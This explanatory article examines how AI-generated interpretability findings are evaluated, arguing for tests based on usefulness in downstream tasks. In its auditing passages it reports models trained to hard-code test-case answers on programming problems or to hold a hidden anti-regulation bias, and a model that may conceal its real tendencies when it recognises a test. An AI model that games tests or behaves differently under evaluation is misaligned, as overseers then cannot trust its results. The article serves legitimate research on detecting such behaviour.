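# Usefulness on a practical task as the test for accepting AI-generated interpretability findings

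## What are AI-generated interpretability findings, and how are they usually judged?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. The inner workings of a large language model (the kind of network behind chatbots) come from training rather than being written by hand, and its developers mostly do not know what its parts do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of finding out into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the description is right.

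An interpretability finding is a claim about what some internal part of a model represents or does. It is AI-generated if a language model produced all or part of it. Language models now do much of this describing, and they can describe millions of parts of another model, more than any group of people could read, let alone check. One proposed standard would accept a finding only if using it improves the result of a practical, measurable task. The standards in common use are looser, and they grew out of how researchers produce the findings.

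### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. At every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Any information the model has extracted from the text so far must be somewhere in these activations.

Each neuron in the model computes one number in the list, but reading the list one neuron at a time mostly doesn't work. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-page requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One proposed cause, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) also puts forward, is superposition.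 Under this hypothesis, the model has to keep track of more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of values across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. Sharkey and colleagues think it unclear whether the hypothesis is true or only useful.

Both groups tried to recover the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form it has two layers:

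$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one token. The encoder ($W_E$, $b_E$) turns it into a longer list $h$, and the ReLU function replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder ($W_D$, $b_D$) turns $h$ back into $\hat{x}$, an attempt at the original. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss as small as possible:

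$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The term $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the attempt. The term $\lambda \|h\|_1$ is the sparsity penalty: the sum of the entries of $h$, times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. With $\lambda$ at zero, nothing would stop every entry of $h$ from being active all the time. With $\lambda$ very large, the cheapest solution would be to switch everything off and reconstruct nothing. In between, the SAE accounts for each token with a small number of active entries. (Researchers usually also fix the length of the columns of $W_D$. Otherwise training could shrink $h$ and enlarge $W_D$ to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.)

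A feature is one entry of the dictionary. Its direction is a column of $W_D$, and its activity on each token is the matching entry of $h$, which is usually zero. Many papers call a feature a latent.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token. Its best-known feature responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The decomposition was far from complete. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The details of SAEs have since changed, but Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, still calls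 them a core tool.

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't measure whether its features mean anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, points out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active feature per token could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and give no insight. A low loss therefore doesn't show that a feature stands for something a person could name, and when a feature does, a person or a program still has to supply the name.

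### How a language model labels a feature

The idea of giving that job to a language model goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at the AI company OpenAI, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They worked on neurons, before SAEs were common. GPT-4 was given texts on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of some text. The score was mostly the correlation between predicted and real activity, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in their class notes *Automated Interpretability*. In its announcement of the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported applying this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000, or about one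 in 300, scored 0.8 or more.

The same procedure gives higher scores for SAE features than for neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open version of it, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

1. Run the model and its SAE over a large body of text (ten million tokens in their case) and record where each feature is active.
2. For one feature, show a language model 40 short excerpts in which it is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description of what they share. This description is the label.
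3. Give the label to a scoring model, together with new texts that carry no marks, and ask which of them activate the feature.
4. Compare the answers with the SAE's real activity.

For a feature active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the label began with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". They estimate that writing labels for a million features costs about $200, while scoring 100,000 of them by the method above costs $588. Checking a label therefore costs about thirty times as much as writing it, even when machines do both.

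The result of the comparison is the explanation score. In the form that SAEBench uses, it is plain accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $M$ is the number of test texts, $y_m$ is 1 if the feature is active in text $m$ and 0 if not, $\hat{y}_m$ is the scoring model's guess, and the bracket is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as using 14 short texts, of which four come from places where the feature is active and ten are random. Suppose the scoring model finds three of the four active texts and wrongly picks two of the random ones. It has classified 3 + 8 = 11 texts correctly, so the score is 11/14, or about 0.79.

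A useless label can get close to that score. Most features are inactive on most text, so a scoring model that ignored the label and answered "none" would usually be right about all ten random texts and score 10/14, or 0.71. A label so narrow that it identifies only one of the four active texts, with no false alarms, also scores 11/14. Chanin measured an average of 0.839 on a standard SAE, which is a little under 12 out of 14 texts on a test of this size. Scores from different set-ups are also hard to compare. Paulo and colleagues, for example, tuned their pipeline on 100 active and 100 inactive texts per feature, where answering "none" every time scores only 0.5.

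The choice of excerpts also shapes the label. When Paulo and colleagues showed the labelling model only the texts with the strongest activity, the labels were concise and specific but missed much of the weaker activity. When they sampled across the whole range, the labels were sometimes too broad to mean much. One of their published labels scored 0.68 and reads, in part, "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which fits almost any sentence in English.

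### Labels, readings and hypotheses

A label describes one feature across all the texts where it is active. Language models also produce free-text readings of activations, which don't require a feature dictionary and describe what the activations hold at one point in one text. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model learns to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, which it receives as part of its input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a version that can be trained without questions that have known answers. One copy of the model turns an activation into a paragraph of text, another tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone, and training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

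These readings can be valuable. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker recurred in the readings. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. But the training rewards reconstruction, and truth only indirectly, so readings can be false. One stated that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Errors about the text are easy to catch by reading it, but errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to detect, and Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods. The problem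 remained as of September 2026. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which proposes a remedy, notes that such descriptions can still be incomplete or factually wrong.

Finally, an agent reaches its hypothesis through a series of experiments. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing its own next step and using tools. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that together carry out a task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In each round, the agent looked at the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. For instance, it could replace one component's output with the output from a different sentence and see how the prediction changed. It averaged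 14 tool calls per component before settling on an answer. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) applied a similar loop to individual features and report sharper explanations than labels written in one go.

### What counts as a good finding

The oldest test for accepting a finding is whether it looks right to a person who compares the label with the texts where the feature is most active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passes easily, since its strongest activity is almost entirely on references to the bridge. But it is also weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions, and a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023)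 tested the GPT-4 explanations as literal claims that a neuron is active on all texts about a concept and no others, and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

A high score from a judge model is the ground for acceptance that is practical to apply to large numbers of findings. It still depends somewhat on human impressions, because researchers validate the scoring methods partly by their agreement with people. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against the texts and found rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.69 with the three scoring methods that agreed best. This agreement is decent, but it only concerns whether a label fits the text.

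Agents' hypotheses are harder to score this way, so researchers often check whether the agent reaches the same conclusion as published experts. Haklay and colleagues tried this on six circuits from the literature. Their agent did fairly well, but so did a language model that saw a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own, which suggests that the comparison misses something. Claude Opus 4.1, the model underneath both systems, could recite one of the circuits from memory, down to the individual components, and could guess the outline of another. The experts' conclusions were not always reliable either. The literature described one component as attending to the previous token, but when the team checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. Memory cannot explain everything, since scrambling the experimental results badly enough did hurt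 the agent's accuracy, but a match with the literature is still weak evidence of discovery.

All three grounds concern agreement, whether with a reader's impression, a judge's predictions or an earlier paper. None of them requires the finding to be right about how the part affects the model's output. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a high-scoring explanation might describe only a correlation and fail on unfamiliar text. Researchers can test for this by intervening on the part and observing the output, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) argues that even a plausible explanation should not be accepted without such a test. But passing the test doesn't show that the finding helps anyone do something better than they could without it.

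Researchers have mostly looked for an answer in four kinds of work. Probing means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model generates text, to change its output. For example, when Anthropic turned up the bridge feature for its 2024 demonstration *Golden Gate Claude*, the model's answers began to mention the bridge. Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a model, such as knowledge about dangerous biology, while keeping the rest. Auditing means investigating a model for hidden or unintended objectives or behaviours. People can do this themselves or use an investigator agent, a language model that runs the audit with a set of tools.

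## How would a finding be tested by its usefulness?

Under the proposed usefulness test, a finding passes only if it improves the result on a downstream task over what was possible without it. A downstream task is one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability and whose result they can measure. Making a model more honest is such a task, but finding the circuit for a behaviour is not, because only an interpretability method could succeed at it.

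Suppose an investigator agent is looking for a hidden behaviour in a model, and a language model has labelled one of that model's features "criticism of government regulation". Testing whether this finding is useful takes six steps:

1. State the finding, where it should hold and what someone could do with it.
2. Choose a downstream task on which it ought to help.
3. Build the best available methods that don't use the finding, with the same data and effort.
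4. Choose among all the methods on validation data, meaning data set aside for making such choices.
5. Measure the gain on held-out data, which played no part in training or choosing.
6. Count the cost.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of judging explanations by what people can do with them predates today's language models. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguished three kinds of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanation in a real task, such as diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation of it. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy for quality instead of people, such as how few terms a model has. They thought success in a real application was strong evidence but expensive to get. In this scheme,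 the explanation score is a human-grounded test in which a language model replaces the person.

Stephen Casper of MIT argued for this kind of test in AI safety in a series of twelve essays that began with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023). In a later essay, Casper listed three ways a tool can show engineering value: by predicting how a system will handle unusual inputs, guiding edits that control what the system does, or replacing the system with a simpler one that does the same job. In a May interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper added that engineering applications signal whether the field is making progress.

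In the same year, Casper, Li and colleagues applied this standard to image classifiers in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted twelve faults in a classifier, one of which made it answer "bullfrog" whenever a picture contained a small smiley face. Because they knew the faults, they could measure whether a tool helped anyone find them. They first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered for the classifier's answer. Even on images that contained a fault's trigger, most of these tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating it. For tools that generate their own images, the team measured whether people could work out the trigger from those images. Using people was slow and costly, and Casper reports that an image model did poorly as a substitute. Investigator agents have since made this kind of test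 much easier to repeat.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a related argument in an August 2024 talk. The written version, *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, addresses the worry that an insight may be illusory, or true but unimportant. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, and an insight that solves a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy problem, is less likely to be trivial.

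By December 2025 the usual term at Google DeepMind was "proxy task". Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defines it as an objective task that gives empirical feedback and tracks progress towards a "North Star", the real goal. For instance, the goal might be to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Nobody can study those models yet, so the proxy task is to suppress such behaviour in a model that exists today. The team considers this extremely similar to a downstream task, but wants the link to a larger goal because a downstream task can confirm that an insight is true without making it important. (Doshi-Velez and Kim had used "proxy tasks" for evaluations without people, which is nearly the opposite.)

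A proxy task can also be less strict than the usefulness test, which always requires comparison with other methods. Google DeepMind treats that comparison as crucial mainly when a project contributes a method. For projects that contribute understanding, Google DeepMind accepts a correct, non-trivial prediction about what an intervention will do. In a 2026 position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues call the general idea behind the usefulness test "actionability", the extent to which insights enable concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

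### A suitable task and a fair opponent

Stating the finding takes care, because labels often leave out their scope. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined a feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms and found that it was inactive on the French translation. A finding about English text can be tested in English alone, but a finding about the concept of a living room also needs to be tested in other languages.

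In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that they had looked for a task that was objectively measurable, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by tricks absent from the training data. They expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to pick up fewer accidental patterns in that data, and so to cope better with new tricks.

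It is reasonable to choose tasks where a finding might have an edge, because many tasks already have good solutions. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that standard machine learning is the better choice for problems that people can readily detect from a model's behaviour. But a win on a task selected to favour the finding is little evidence that it helps on other tasks. A loss on such a task is more worrying, though Smith and colleagues don't treat any single loss as strong evidence, because it isn't yet clear which tasks suit SAEs best.

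The comparison also needs a baseline, the simpler method that the finding has to beat. Marks calls for a "fair fight", in which the baseline can use everything the interpretability method uses. If a method uses some honesty data to make a model more honest, the baselines should include telling the model to be honest, showing it a few of the examples, and training it on the data. Explanations written by people are another natural baseline for an AI-generated finding. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended comparing explanations with human-written ones, which would show whether the automation loses anything.

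Researchers should compare a finding with the best existing baseline, which they can easily miss. Marks had helped develop a method that stops a classifier from relying on gender when predicting people's professions from their biographies. The method finds internal units related to gender and switches them off. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training is a competitive alternative. Deleting words would fail on many similar tasks, but the interpretability method might too. Until someone finds a task on which the two perform differently, Marks worries that the method is only an elaborate way of deleting words.

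A fair test puts equal effort into the interpretability method and the baselines it is compared with. Kantamneni and colleagues used five kinds of classifier for their baselines and tried ten settings of each. Smith and colleagues did extra work on the SAEs after disappointing early results. They suspected that SAEs trained without real chat responses might have missed features that mattered for the task, so they trained new ones on chats and also adapted the old ones before drawing a conclusion.

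### Measuring the gain

The obvious measure is to compare the best method that uses the finding with the best one that doesn't. Kantamneni and colleagues ask a slightly different question, which is how much better off someone would be with the new method added to the methods they already have. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach. Write $B$ for the set of methods available without the finding and $F$ for the methods that use it. The gain is

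$$G = S_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B \cup F)\big) - S_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B)\big), \qquad m^*(M) = \arg\max_{m \in M} S_{\text{val}}(m)$$

Here $S_{\text{val}}$ is a method's score on validation data, $S_{\text{test}}$ is its score on held-out data, and $m^*(M)$ is the method in the set $M$ with the best validation score. The gain is the held-out score of the method you would choose with the finding available, minus the held-out score of the one you would choose without it.

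Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Suppose the best baseline has an AUROC of 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on held-out data.

| Method using the finding: validation | Held-out | Chosen? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.91 | yes | +0.02 |
| 0.88 | 0.93 | no | 0 |
| 0.91 | 0.87 | yes | −0.02 |

In the middle row, nobody would have benefited from the method even though it was better on the held-out data, because nobody could have known that when choosing. In the last row, the finding did harm because it looked good on the validation data and displaced a better method.

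If researchers try enough SAEs, one will probably beat the baseline on the held-out data by luck, and reporting only that one will show an advantage that isn't there. Choosing the method on validation data removes this bias from the reported score. Each added candidate can still do harm, because a lucky validation score might lead researchers to choose it over a better method. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE methods at once may put SAEs at a disadvantage for this reason. They also acknowledge a small bias in the SAEs' favor, because they used held-out scores when deciding which SAEs to include.

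The approach relies on the validation data resembling the held-out data. When Kantamneni and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels, the validation labels were corrupt too, so choosing by validation score no longer made sense. The same problem arose when they tested on translated text. In both cases, they fixed one SAE method and one baseline and compared them directly.

The formula also leaves out computation. An SAE needs a lot of it before it produces a single feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each SAE, on models that are small by current standards. That is easier to justify if thousands of findings come from the same SAE, and harder if a linear probe would have done the job in minutes. The cleanest solution is probably to allow both sides the same total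 computation, but that is hard to do. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an investigator agent stops after writing 25,000 tokens, whichever tools it has. The limit excludes the tools' output, so if a tool runs a second language model in the background, that model's work isn't counted.

### How many runs are enough?

An investigator agent may find a behaviour in one run and miss it in the next, so the gain has to be large compared with the luck of the runs. Take the agent from the start of this section, again with invented numbers. Without the label it finds the planted behaviour in 8 of 50 runs, or 16%. With the label it succeeds in 14 of 50, or 28%. The gain is 12 percentage points, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

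$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{50} + \frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{50}} \approx 0.082$$

or about 8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from −4 to +28 points. The label might have nearly tripled the success rate or slightly reduced it, so 50 runs of each kind can't decide the matter.

With 200 runs of each kind and the same success rates (32 and 56 successes), the standard error falls to about 4 points. The interval now extends from about 4 to 20 points and excludes zero. Quadrupling the number of runs only halves the error, so confirming a small gain, such as 3 points at similar success rates, would take thousands of runs.

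Large effects can be detected with far fewer runs than small ones. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times per model with each set of tools. On a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour once without SAE features and 8 times with them. Chance alone would rarely produce this gain of 44 percentage points, which has a standard error of about 14.

Even so, this case is weaker evidence than it looks. The team picked it as an illustration from nearly 700 pairings of 56 models with 12 tools, and a few large differences could appear by chance among that many comparisons. The model was also one of 12 that the team had used while developing its tools, so it wasn't held out. But the SAE did bring up features about AI governance, and the agent used them to reach the right answer, which makes pure luck a less likely explanation.

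More runs on one model can only show whether the finding helps with that model. If the claim is that a kind of finding helps auditors in general, the number of models matters more than the number of runs, and the models should differ in how they were trained.

### Controls that credit the finding itself

Even if the 200 runs show a gain, the label may be false. The agent with the label also had more text to read and more ideas to try, and either could have helped. To test for this, controls replace the finding with something that resembles it but lacks its content.

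When a task uses a feature's direction, as steering does, the natural control is a random direction of the same length. If the random direction changes the output just as much, there is nothing special about the feature. Korznikov and colleagues applied this kind of control to whole dictionaries of features. One version of their SAEs kept the directions at their random starting values throughout training, another let them move only a limited distance from those values, and a third kept the encoder random instead. These versions did about as well as ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and at making targeted changes to a model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

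A good score on these tasks is therefore little evidence that the dictionary has found the model's own concepts. The result doesn't show that learning is pointless, because the rest of each SAE was still trained, and the version with limited movement allowed a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which is quite a lot.

Comparing a steering direction with a random one can't rule out every alternative explanation. Google DeepMind discusses a case in which researchers steered a model away from recognising that it was being tested, after which it misbehaved more often. The model may have been hiding its real tendencies during tests, or the direction may also have contained something about misbehaviour and caused it. The team doubts the second explanation, but a random direction can't help distinguish the two because it would probably neither stop the model from recognising tests nor make it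 misbehave.

The control for labels is to shuffle them, so that the agent gets the same features and tools but each feature carries another feature's label. If the agent still finds the behaviour in 28% of runs, the meaning of the labels contributed nothing, and a list of varied topics may have been enough to make it ask better questions. Haklay and colleagues ran a similar check when they scrambled the experimental results that their agent saw.

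The remaining control takes away the tool's access to the model's internals. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two earlier methods of describing activations in words, using questions about simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. In the control, the describing model saw the text itself and no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both the describing model and the model being described, the control answered 64% of the questions correctly. The better of the two methods also averaged 64%, so a user would have learned as much by giving the original text to a chatbot. The other method averaged 38%.

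Li and colleagues conclude that these questions are unsuitable for evaluating such methods, because a model can answer them without the activations. They then tested cases in which the describing model had knowledge that the other model lacked, and found that the describing model often answered from that knowledge. A description can therefore be factually correct but still misrepresent the model it is supposed to describe.

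Each control adds another set of runs. With 200 runs each for the real label, no label and shuffled labels, the invented audit would need 600 in total. It would need more if shuffled labels helped a little, because the real label's advantage over them would be smaller and harder to detect.

### The test applies to a bundle

To use a feature, someone has to choose it from among thousands, usually with the help of a label or a statistical rule, and then apply it to the task. The measured gain therefore always comes from the combination of the feature, its label, the rule that selected it and the way it was used. Controls help to show which of these matter, but any test still needs some way to choose the feature and use it.

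How features are selected can matter a lot for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature two scores, based on the words its direction promotes most directly. The input score measures how well those words match the text on which the feature is active, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when steered with the feature. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. An ordinary label is based on the texts where a feature is active, so it can be accurate and still lead someone to choose a feature that steers badly. The result covers one family of models and steering with one feature at a time, but there is similar evidence for groups of features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor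 Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, the usual practice of taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice.

Some tests leave out part of the bundle. To build their SAE classifiers, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a linear classifier to them. The main comparison did not use the features' labels, and the SAEs brought no consistent gain. That result is evidence about the features and this way of using them, but not about whether the labels were right.

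In audits, the result also depends on the agent's skill. One AuditBench model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The SAE brought up a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can provide relevant evidence without improving the agent's results. The same finding might have passed the test with a more capable agent.

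Researchers can narrow down the cause of a failure by changing one part of the bundle at a time, for example by giving the same features to a different agent or by keeping the agent and selecting features by another rule. But if they keep changing parts until something works, they are again choosing the winner after seeing the results. They then need to test the new combination on fresh held-out data, and they should give the baselines the same number of attempts.

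## Do explanations that score well also prove useful?

Wang and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how well a feature's explanation scores and how useful the feature is for steering. If the relationship were strong, researchers could rely on explanation scores, which cost less than a cent per feature, and skip most usefulness tests, which take many runs and a fair baseline.

### Explanation scores and steering

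The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. For each SAE, the researchers drew 100 labelled features at random and averaged their explanation scores. They then steered the model with each of these features while it answered ordinary instructions. GPT-4o mini gave each answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept in the label, staying on topic and reading fluently. The steering score, taken from the AxBench benchmark, combines the three ratings and is zero if any rating is zero.

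Most attempts at steering failed. The three models had average steering scores of 0.13, 0.14 and 0.17. Because ratings are whole numbers, the lowest steering score above zero is 1, so at most about one answer in six had any success.

To compare the two scores, the team used Kendall's rank coefficient, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. Ignoring ties, it is

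$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The coefficient is 1 if the SAE with the better explanation score always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no relationship. Across all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, it was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). This means the SAE with the higher explanation score steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

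The relationship varied with the design of the SAE. For four of the five designs, the coefficient was between 0.32 and 0.42, but for the fifth, the Gated SAE, it was −0.20, with an interval wide enough to include zero. It also seemed to weaken as more features were active at once:

| SAEs compared | All sampled features | Features chosen for their effect on the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.42) | 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
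| About 50 active features per token | 0.54 (0.16 to 0.87) | 0.25 (−0.18 to 0.63) |
| About 80 | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.63) | 0.29 (−0.07 to 0.59) |
| About 160 | 0.18 (−0.25 to 0.55) | 0.12 (−0.24 to 0.42) |
| About 320 | 0.18 (−0.16 to 0.52) | 0.12 (−0.35 to 0.52) |
| About 520 | −0.22 (−0.59 to 0.16) | −0.18 (−0.65 to 0.35) |
| About 820 | −0.05 (−0.44 to 0.38) | 0.01 (−0.37 to 0.36) |

Each sparsity level has only 15 SAEs, so the individual rows are uncertain. Their average in the middle column is 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. This is lower than the overall figure, which suggests that some of the overall relationship comes from sparsity, perhaps because sparser SAEs tend to do better on both scores.

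The right-hand column comes from a second experiment. Wang and colleagues suspected that the many features that hardly steer at all were distorting the result, so they looked for features with a large effect on the model's next token. If $p_1$ is the probability of the model's most likely next token, their measure is

$$\Delta C = \big(-\log p_1^{\text{amplified}}\big) - \big(-\log p_1^{\text{normal}}\big)$$

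Suppose the top token normally has probability 0.2, and amplifying a feature produces a top token with probability 0.8. Then $\Delta C$ is 0.22 − 1.61 = −1.39, so amplifying the feature makes the model much more confident. The team picked features with a large $\Delta C$ in either direction. Selecting features this way roughly doubled the steering scores, to between 0.29 and 0.40, and the coefficient fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

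This drop is weaker evidence than it looks. For each SAE, the team tried several selections, some with only a few features, and kept the one that steered best. Scores based on a few features are noisy, and noise pulls a rank correlation towards zero. The team also still used the average explanation score over the original 100 features, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chosen features had good labels.

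The team's results for individual features are more direct evidence. When they steered with only the top tenth of features by explanation score, the average steering score fell by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and by 19% on Gemma 2 9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen. On the two Gemma models, accepting only the best-explained features would therefore have worked worse than ignoring the explanation scores.

### Why a good label can go with poor steering

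One feature in Gemma 2 2B is labeled "the symbol 'pi' in mathematical expressions". It has a perfect explanation score of 1.00 but a steering score of 0. The label can still be true, because it describes when the feature is active, not what the feature does to the output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a mathematical reason why these two things can come apart. Let $y$ be some measure of the output, such as the model's preference for one word over another. Adding a small amount $\epsilon$ of a feature's direction $d$ to the activations $x$ changes it by roughly

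$$\Delta y \approx \epsilon \, \nabla_x y \cdot d$$

A feature's activity depends on the earlier layers, but the gradient $\nabla_x y$ depends on what the later layers do with the activations. Data about when a feature is active therefore doesn't, in general, determine what happens when someone changes the feature.

Guo and colleagues also tested this on four model–SAE pairs by switching off single features. When this changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe was right in only 17–35% of cases, which is worse than guessing. Guo and colleagues studied the statistics that researchers use to find features, not explanation scores, but explanation scores also use only data about when a feature is active.

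The opposite case, a badly explained feature that steers well, is less convincing. Another feature in Gemma 2 2B, labeled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", has an explanation score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32. The explanation score means the scoring model got 8 of 14 texts right, fewer than the 10 it would get by always answering "none". But the steering judge uses the same label, and almost any sentence contains words about actions or processes, so the steering score may be high only because the label is so vague.

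Both scores rely on the label and on a language model's judgement, which is a problem for the whole comparison. A vague label can lower one score and raise the other, so part of the gap may come from the labels rather than the features. Wang and colleagues say they use "utility" to mean only steering. They expect labels to be valuable for other work they didn't test, such as filtering training data.

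### Does better reconstruction help with practical tasks?

Researchers usually compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to find out whether progress on this measure carries over to anything else. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and evaluated them on eight measures:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
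| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations |
| Explanation score | How well a label predicts where a feature is active |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few features detect a known concept, such as the language of a text |
| Feature absorption | How often a feature is inactive where it should be active because a narrower feature has replaced it |
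| RAVEL | Whether editing features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
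| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the features for one concept harms only the classifier for that concept |

Unlearning and spurious correlation removal come closest to downstream tasks. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and feature absorption as diagnostic.

In tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on other measures. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. But this result may depend on the model. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the Matryoshka SAE lost its advantage at removing spurious correlations, perhaps because the model represents concepts such as professions only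 weakly.

Feature absorption shows how training for sparsity can make features worse. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a feature for each would need both to be active whenever a text mentions a pig. It can avoid activating both by turning the mammal feature into "mammals except pigs". This lowers the sparsity penalty, but anyone who relies on the feature to detect mammals will miss the pigs. Similarly, a feature for words starting with S might miss 5% of them for no apparent reason. The obvious label would still be right most of the time, so it could easily score well despite these gaps.

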